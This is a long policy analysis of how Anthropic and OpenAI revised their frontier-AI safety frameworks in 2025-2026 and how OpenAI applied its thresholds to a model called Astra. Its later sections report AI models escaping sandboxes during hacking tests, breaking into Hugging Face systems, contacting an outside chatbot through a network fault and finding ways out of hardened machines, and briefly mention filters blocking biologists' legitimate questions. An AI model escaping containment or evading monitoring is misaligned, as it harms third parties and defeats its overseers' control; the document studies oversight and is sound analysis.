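On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of people its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, among others. According to Anthropic's changelog, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded before were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee secretly working for a foreign government. A new footnote excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

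Anthropic applied the word "sophisticated" to anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic had intended to end persistent high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access instead, with a colleague's approval. Under the new footnote, everyone who could request that temporary access fell outside the standard. Anthropic wrote that it was committed to improving its protections against these people, but it no longer had to show that those protections were good enough.

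Anthropic argued that these insiders made little difference to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For weapons, it worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model. For a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, the main danger was that the model would sabotage Anthropic's own work, which it could do without being stolen.

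The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private. But a thief can sell or publish the weights. One theft then gives an unguarded model to as many people as a jailbreak would, and the company can't patch it. The argument about research is weaker. A model that can replace junior researchers would be very useful to a rival laboratory or a government, and Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for such models until they could dramatically accelerate the whole field. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. Anthropic still had to keep criminal gangs out, but controls that can't stop an engineer from copying the weights may not stop a gang that has taken over the engineer's account.

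How much the change mattered depends on how many employees had the relevant access, and Anthropic did not give a number. If ten people out of a thousand had it, the change was small, but if four hundred did, Anthropic no longer required itself to guard against much of its technical staff.

Because of the timing, critics also asked whether Anthropic had met the old standard. Anthropic may have met it with measures that were too expensive to keep up, or may have thought the old wording had always been a mistake. It may also have fallen short, in which case the policy would have required it to adopt substitutes that gave the same level of assurance and to pause training comparable models. No public evidence shows that it fell short, but outsiders had no way to check.

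#### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without deciding that the model had reached the weapons threshold, an expensive step that it could probably have avoided. It called the step "precautionary and provisional", as a reader noted in a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a May 2025 article by a freelance journalist. The reader was confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one treated as if it had.

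*Activating ASL3 Protections* says that Anthropic must apply the stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the stronger safeguards are unnecessary. If the evidence left a 15 percent chance that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's rule would probably require the full set of safeguards, while a rule that applied only after a proven crossing would require none.

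The precaution became a duty once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But nobody outside the company could have forced it to reach that conclusion, and a company that wanted to avoid the duty could have reported that its model was well below the threshold. Anthropic had also started early. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to implement the standard even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its most recent model at the time, did not need it.

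The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic later said the policy had pushed it to develop them. If Anthropic was right that jailbreaks were a bigger danger than theft, the classifiers probably improved safety more than the footnote reduced it.

#### The promise to define ASL-4 first

Until March 2025, Anthropic had promised to define each safety level's tests one level ahead. On a natural reading, the tests for ASL-4 should have been ready before it released a model that needed ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that Anthropic released a model it considered risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

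Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May, because that policy no longer contained the promise. It also had a technical defence under the older text. It had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and since October 2024 it had used "ASL" for sets of safeguards instead of models, so the phrase "an ASL-3 model" no longer had an exact meaning.

A reader of Anthropic's 2023 policy might have expected the company to define ASL-4 in writing before releasing Opus 4. By May 2025, Anthropic had written down the next capability thresholds, and it was still required to confirm that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. But for the ASL-4 safeguards against weapons, it wrote only that it planned to add more information in a future update, and it never did. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes that the next major version of the policy dropped the ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic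 had never clearly defined.

This promise was closer to pre-registration than almost anything else in the policy, because it would have kept Anthropic from tailoring the next level to the safeguards it already had. Under the commitment that replaced it, Anthropic would define the next level at about the time when the definition mattered most to its business.

### OpenAI's limits on deployment and development

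OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk score with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The framework gave the example of a newly trained model that scores high for persuasion. OpenAI would have to delay its release until safeguards brought the score down to medium, and tighten security against anyone likely to steal it, such as foreign disinformation groups. Staff would keep testing the model with and without safeguards, and a qualified outside auditor, if OpenAI could find one, would confirm the result before release.

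OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* repeated both ceilings in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI replaced them. Before release, a model at High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical requires a halt.

OpenAI had a good reason to change the method. In its changelog, OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to run the capability tests again on the safeguarded model. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score close to zero on an exam full of dangerous questions, but this doesn't show what happens when someone works hard to get past the refusals. Even a trick that rarely succeeds will probably work for an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and sets a level of effectiveness that it should reach. (In 2023, OpenAI had also planned to test the safeguarded model under worst-case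 conditions, so the old method need not have been that naive.)

But OpenAI removed the ceiling along with the method. It could have kept a fixed standard for the remaining risk and changed only how it measured that risk. "Medium" had a written definition, which in biology, for example, meant that a model could help experts make a known threat but did not enable people with only basic training to do so. Because "sufficiently" has no such definition, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership must judge whether the standard is met.

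The group considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including what is publicly known about their safeguards. Weak safeguards at a rival company can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient, even if OpenAI never uses the clause it wrote for that situation.

OpenAI's 2025 text was stricter in one respect. The 2023 ceiling on deployment covered external releases. The 2025 text also requires safeguards before large-scale use inside OpenAI of a model with High hacking ability, in case the model acts against the company's wishes.

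#### The clause about rivals

OpenAI can invoke its clause about rivals if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, as long as it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
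- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced a change, but they would have much more trouble checking its judgement about overall risk. Suppose a rival's model leads to ten serious attacks a year, and OpenAI estimates that weaker safeguards on its own model would add half an attack. OpenAI might reasonably decide that a 5 percent increase is not meaningful. But if ten developers each reason this way and add half an attack, the total rises from ten to fifteen.

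OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This prevents its safeguards from being weaker than the rival's, but lets them be only slightly stronger. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful company with a dangerous model would set the minimum level of protection for all of them.

METR had already suggested in 2023 that developers write an exit into their policies, in case careful companies slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. It also wanted any company that used the exit to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI committed to less, since it must announce the lower safeguards but can still say that overall risk has barely changed.

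### Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, although the company expected interim measures to make stronger restrictions rare. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Most of the changes concerned levels above ASL-3. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

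| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures or, failing those, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights, with a pause in training if security falls short | No general duty to pause |
| A model can dramatically speed up AI research | At least enough security to stop theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious research projects on security, with state-level protection as a recommendation to the whole industry |
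| A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act | Anthropic has no duty to adopt the stronger safeguards in the first place |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | No separate rule | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

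The recommendations to the industry are the most demanding part of the new policy. Anthropic thinks that at each threshold a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It uses the recommendations to guide its own plans but does not commit to following them unilaterally. This may make them less persuasive, since a company has trouble telling others to accept a burden it has declined itself.

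Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It promised to try not to lower a goal just because it was failing to reach it. By 2 April, about five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had met two goals by launching a set of security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching research projects is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to produce, though Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

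Anthropic's risk reports assess the overall danger from its models, including models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain in each report whether the benefits justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe those rivals and what it did to alert the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report. In some cases, outside experts also review it.

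Finally, Anthropic made some commitments that depend on its rivals, covering models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

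The second of these duties to delay applies to Anthropic only if all its rivals are careful enough. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. For the duty to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it admitted that it will often lack the information. It promised to try to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost, but it might not delay a model to do so.

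#### The collective-action argument

A collective-action problem arises when everyone would be better off if they all held back, but anyone who holds back alone does worse. Anthropic's argument that it faces one goes roughly like this:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If Anthropic paused, some of its rivals would carry on with weaker safeguards.
3. Those rivals would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
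4. This loss could add more risk than the pause removed.
5. At the higher levels, one company may be unable to provide the required safeguards, so keeping the promise would mean pausing.
6. Reaching a threshold is unlikely to persuade governments and rivals to join in, because the evidence is ambiguous and politicians have been more interested in competitiveness.

Anthropic concluded that it should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

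The main question is whether pausing could add more risk than it removes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if everyone continues, and 2 of those percentage points come from Anthropic's own models. If pausing makes the rest of the industry more dangerous by 3 points, the total rises to 11 percent. If it does so by only 1 point, the total falls to 9 percent. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in concluding that pausing raises the total, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

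Critics of the rewrite also pointed out that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that always moves as fast as the least careful developer gradually stops being the careful one. Every developer can tell itself that it is more responsible than the others. If they all continue for that reason, nobody pauses, even when all of them would prefer to. Anthropic could reply that it would still use better safeguards than its rivals at the same speed. Better safeguards have some value, but this is a much weaker claim than saying its risks are acceptable.

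The evidence that one company can't meet the higher standards is weaker than it appears. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers in the world, as "currently not possible". But GovAI points out that the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to RAND's Security Level 4, and the quotation doesn't show that Level 4 is out of reach, though Anthropic had expected that a model able to accelerate the whole field might need more than ASL-4. Anthropic also says it was able to implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, so it kept its promise at the only level where it tried to.

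Anthropic's experience with biology supports its point about ambiguous evidence. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results come in.

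GovAI thinks a pause would still have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Defenders of the rewrite replied that a company that stopped on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. They also argued that a company near the front of AI development is in a better position to call for everyone to slow down.

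The political part of the argument has weakened somewhat since February 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on shared limits, so at least one large rival was willing to discuss slowing down together. Critics had also noted that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI commit to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. That commitment is quite close to what Anthropic had stopped promising, although the code leaves much of the judgement to the company.

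#### How conditional the old promise was

Many people objected that Anthropic had promised to pause unconditionally and was now inventing a condition. The objection is more accurate for the first version of the policy than for the second. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. The second version, which took effect in October 2024, made the promise conditional. In a footnote, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

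GovAI still thinks that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. In the debate after the rewrite, one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of it. Defenders answered that they had seen few specific examples of such assurances, and that the purpose had always been to prepare the way for regulation, not to bring about a voluntary pause. Some of the people who designed these policies may have intended that. But readers could rely only on what Anthropic published, which included a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

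Since the policy already had an exception, Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked the exception when needed. GovAI argues against this because the company would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk when they added a lot. The same incentive exists under the new policy, where Anthropic can use that claim in a risk report to justify going ahead, though it then needs approval from the board and the trust.

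The new policy does more than make an existing condition easier to see, because it changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. The old policy kept the strong safeguards in place in that case, and Anthropic needed evidence about a rival to lower them. Now the weaker safeguards stay in place unless Anthropic has evidence about its rivals or its own lead that requires it to do more.

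The best argument for the rewrite may be that the old required response was so demanding that it discouraged honest findings about whether a threshold had been met. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, meeting the comparable threshold would have required protection against state-level thieves, or a pause. The announcement fits the argument, although the threshold's definition had also changed by then. It also shows a drawback of encouraging honesty this way, since outsiders learned more about Anthropic's models when the finding obliged the company to do less.

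GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer study, mainly because of the roadmap and the risk reports. It thought a company should be honest about its limits rather than keep commitments it won't follow. But it worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. It also thought Anthropic could have kept more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on safety. GovAI argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

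### Disclosure, wisdom and earlier promises

People who argue about these changes often conflate three questions: whether the company disclosed the change, whether the change was wise, and whether the company kept the promises it made to readers of the earlier text. The answers can differ for the same change.

Of these changes, Anthropic was most open about its 2026 rewrite. It announced the new policy with a long explanation and admitted that parts of the old approach had failed. It also disclosed the change to the insider rule, with its reasons and a marked-up comparison, but called it a "minor revision" and gave readers no way to tell how minor it was. It was less open about dropping the ASL-4 promise. Its website entry mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced, so readers had to open the policy documents to learn that Anthropic had dropped anything.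 The journalist who wrote about the change later corrected his article to add that a marked-up version linked from the website discussed it.

In the changelog for its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained why it no longer reran the capability tests on safeguarded models and mentioned that it was removing the low and medium levels. It did not state plainly that it had also removed the ceilings on deployment and development. It presented the clause about rivals as part of an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the 2023 framework had no such clause.

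It is harder to say which changes were wise, because each judgement depends on something outsiders don't know. For the insider rule, it is how many employees can access systems that process the weights. For OpenAI's new standard, it is how much remaining risk the Safety Advisory Group accepts as "sufficiently" small. For the 2026 rewrite, it is what Anthropic's rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. The companies could publish the first two, at least roughly.

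In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to publish the tests for ASL-4 before a model needed ASL-3, and to pause if safeguards fell behind. It withdrew both promises before either required it to stop anything. OpenAI's ceilings lasted about sixteen months. By OpenAI's account, its models were safe to release throughout that time because they were not yet capable enough to be dangerous. The ceilings never had to block a release, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have obeyed them.

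## OpenAI's thresholds when models crossed them

Three times in the year and a half after April 2025, OpenAI had to apply the rules that replaced its old ceilings. It treated one model as High in biology and another as High in cybersecurity, and determined that a third was Critical. In each case, outsiders can compare what OpenAI had written with what it did.

### The biology rating of 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. OpenAI later said it had been strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls at the time. It had promised in its framework to start on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

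On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice the kind of help the threshold describes, but applied the rating because it was unsure. Anthropic had made much the same decision about Claude Opus 4 eight weeks earlier.

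A High rating in biology mainly requires OpenAI to protect the model against misuse before releasing it and to keep it under security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. To protect against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically and acted against suspicious accounts. OpenAI described the 2026 version of the monitoring as a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, followed by a slower reasoning model that blocks dangerous answers. Outsiders can test these defences by trying to get past them, but security is harder for them to judge. The High standard calls for regular independent audits and public summaries of the findings, but much of it is general good practice, such as restricting access to people who need it.

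OpenAI accepted both duties, though it could have avoided them without obviously breaking its rules. Its framework applies these duties to a model that has crossed the threshold, so the company could have argued that an unproven crossing required nothing. The precaution was also manageable for OpenAI, because a High rating permits release once the safeguards are ready. It may have burdened biologists more than it did OpenAI, because the filters blocked some of their legitimate questions.

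The rating left open whether OpenAI's models had reached the threshold. Fourteen months later, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology only as a precaution.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the autonomy condition

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Two months earlier, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, had reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk.

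A High rating in cybersecurity requires more safeguards than a High rating in biology. Besides security controls and protection against misuse, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model itself acts against the company's wishes. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation and the company's reply.

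The dispute is about the layout of a table that describes each threshold's risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. In the risk column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI described first an increase in ordinary cyberattacks, then a second risk that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model with both abilities might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. In the safeguards column, OpenAI required protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and did not mention autonomy.

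The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that OpenAI needed the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High. OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

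There is something to be said for OpenAI's reading. The column's heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and safeguards against a misaligned model plainly belong with the second risk. If that risk can't arise, the safeguards have little to do. But OpenAI wrote other conditions directly into the safeguards column, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", and could have put autonomy there too. In a separate table, it also listed a misalignment report as a response whenever a model has High capability in any tracked area. That entry is in the row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so it doesn't settle the matter. On the wording alone, the Midas Project probably has the better case. (Strictly, the requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI and not public release, so a breach would also depend on how widely the company's own staff were using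 the model.)

The two readings are closer in practice than they look. In an appendix, OpenAI listed several claims a developer can make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, including that the model can't act autonomously. So even on the watchdog's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. But that reading required OpenAI to show this in a safeguards report, while on OpenAI's reading it was enough that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability to act autonomously in tests.

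OpenAI had only weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that it had no definitive way to assess this capability and relied on proxies while it developed better tests. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already ranked first on benchmarks of autonomous task completion. This makes it hard to be confident that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't carry out a long attack unaided, though it doesn't prove that it could.

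The timing also counts against OpenAI. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", and used the safety report published with the model to explain what it had meant. A scientist who finds an ambiguity in a registered plan should resolve it before seeing the data. OpenAI had been planning for a High rating since at least December, and could have amended the sentence then. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous.

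Nolan reported no resolution of the disagreement between OpenAI and its critics. California's law had required OpenAI to follow its own framework since January, but when Nolan asked in February, the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September, OpenAI still cited autonomy in the system card for Astra, writing that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's hacking ability "and ability to act autonomously". For a Critical model, autonomy didn't need to be mentioned, since the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not the model is autonomous.

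### What OpenAI paused in 2026, and why

In early July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a test of its hacking ability. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It was not Astra, but it escaped a sandbox, which is roughly what OpenAI had warned of in the disputed part of its table.

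OpenAI paused work in response to the breach, and paused more a month later because of Astra's test results. The reasons overlap in some accounts, but most of the pauses can be matched to a cause.

| What OpenAI paused | Main cause | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | The Hugging Face breach | From immediately after the breach, with work resuming case by case |
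| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | The finding that Astra might be Critical | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | Until 28 August |

News reports connected the two-week pause with the threshold more often than any other pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it alongside OpenAI's promise to stop at Critical, and quoted the company calling its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused this training after the breach to harden its systems. OpenAI was also already slowing down before it announced anything about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows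 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. It also began to monitor Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

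On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some of Astra's training and testing had met the new requirements and continued, while "a significant number of workloads" remained on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It kept its largest planned run paused while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

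OpenAI also promised that day to "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run it had been holding back, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It determined that Astra was Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Moving from "cannot rule out" to a determination had taken 25 days.

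### The evidence that Astra was Critical

In brief, a model meets the threshold for Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own, or if it can attack a hardened target in a new way when given a broad goal.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. This is the most striking score but also the least informative, because the flaws were old enough that descriptions of them could have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI thought this might have inflated the result. In one case, the model failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public.

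The scoring is also generous. Astra had five attempts at each flaw and got full credit if any of them succeeded completely. A model that succeeded on 60 percent of its attempts would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of solving a given flaw at least once in five independent attempts, and about a 66 percent chance of solving all 41. So a model that often fails could still get a perfect score. And because the flaws were known and the threshold concerns unknown ones, even an uncontaminated score would be indirect evidence.

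OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that researchers had disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which is closer to what the threshold describes.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

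- In the browser trial, Astra found several unknown flaws and took control of the machine running the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.
- In the operating-system trial, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a hardened system and gained full control within 12 hours.

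These trials fit the threshold's wording much better than the benchmarks do. The flaws were new, the software was widely used, and the experts did not help. OpenAI's response to its mistake over the first browser build is also somewhat reassuring, because the company checked a dramatic success, found a problem with it and ran the harder version.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. In its tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for Sol. The successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

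It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with OpenAI's trials. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer helpers. A model that needs 41 hours to break into a browser would fail a test that stopped after ten hours.

The first criterion depends on "many" and "hardened", two words that OpenAI never defined. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, which are too few to count as "many" systems. Irregular's 86 successes are many, but none was against a fully hardened target. The second criterion fits more easily, because an attack on a hardened browser from a single instruction comes close to meeting it, although a laboratory target has no staff defending it. OpenAI did not explain which criterion Astra had met, but its summary of what the model could do follows the first.

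OpenAI could have cited Irregular's report as a reason to keep Astra below Critical, but it classified the model as Critical despite the doubt. It deserves some credit for that, though less because of the timing. By 1 September, OpenAI had restarted its large training run and judged its safeguards good enough for release, so classifying Astra as Critical was no longer likely to stop either one. OpenAI made the harder decision on 7 August, when it publicly admitted that the model might be Critical and paused work because of it.

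OpenAI gives indicative thresholds for its biology benchmarks but not for its cybersecurity benchmarks. Nobody outside the company can tell, for example, what score on the new V8 test would have counted as a sign of Critical ability before Astra took the test. The determination rested on expert judgement about the trials. That was probably the right evidence to rely on, but OpenAI did not measure it against a published standard.

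### Clause by clause

Here is how OpenAI's conduct compares with the main promises in its April 2025 text.

| What OpenAI wrote | What it did with Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It will start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls on 7 August | Applied as written |
| A model that has reached Critical, or that it forecasts will reach it, needs extra safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | Applied, though the containment later failed once |
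| It will halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of the new controls and continued the rest | Depends on when the duty began |
| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Leadership decided that they did, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Procedure followed, with a standard that outsiders can't check |
| It will publish its test results and its reasons for deploying | Published the determination on 1 September and a long system card on 3 September | Applied as written |
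| It expects to update the framework before any model is Critical | Promised a rewrite on 18 August and judged Astra under the old text | Did not happen |

#### When the duty to halt began

If the duty begins with a determination, it began on 1 September. By then OpenAI had already decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so the company complied without having to halt. But on this reading, a developer can always avoid a halt by delaying its determination until its safeguards are ready, and the clause would restrain only developers that failed to do so.

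If the duty begins when OpenAI can't rule out that a model is Critical, it began on 7 August, and OpenAI did not fully comply unless it had specified a Critical standard by then. OpenAI might argue that it had, because the clause requires it only to specify the safeguards, which could mean writing them down, and it published a list of controls that day. But the list was an outline, and the account of 18 August describes requirements that OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" in the weeks since the breach. If the outline was too thin to count and the later requirements were enough, OpenAI kept developing Astra in violation of its rule for up to eleven days.

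The framework gives some support to the later date. OpenAI required extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but attached the requirement to halt development only to the threshold itself. This can fairly be read to mean that OpenAI had to add protection for a model that might be Critical, but did not have to halt its development. OpenAI's conduct in August fits this reading well.

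On the other hand, the threshold describes what a model can do, not what OpenAI has decided about it. When OpenAI announced the determination, it said it had gathered more evidence and run more tests. It did not report that Astra had become much better at hacking since 7 August. If the model was Critical in September, it was probably Critical in August too. A rule that applies only once the company is sure does not restrict the model during the period when the company understands the danger least.

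OpenAI's earlier ratings make its partial response to Astra harder to excuse. In biology, OpenAI was unsure whether its model had reached High and applied the full set of High safeguards anyway, including filters and monitoring. With Astra, it was unsure whether the model had reached Critical and applied only part of the Critical response. On 7 August, it cited the biology case and wrote that it was "applying the same principle", but it followed that principle only in part, since it did not order a complete halt.

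The partial pause has a good practical defence. A complete halt would have stopped the training that teaches Astra to refuse attacks and respect restrictions, and the tests that show whether it does. A model running in an isolated and monitored environment is also much less dangerous than the same model with internet access. If OpenAI had written its clause to allow safety work and development under approved controls, few people would have objected. But it wrote "halt further development", and outsiders had no way to know that it would interpret this as slowing development.

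#### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's safeguards had to sufficiently minimise the risk both during development and after release. The best public test of the safeguards during development came on 20 September, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a fault in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two more layers of protection.

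In August, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had the highest priority, they took about five times as long. The breach was small and the monitoring worked, so the layered design was largely effective. But the isolation that was supposed to make it safe to resume training had a flaw. By late October, when OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared, the company had used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and the models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

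OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That would have made little difference on 20 September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the instruction.

OpenAI relied on several layers of safeguards for the release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Four private companies tried to find a jailbreak that left the model capable, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

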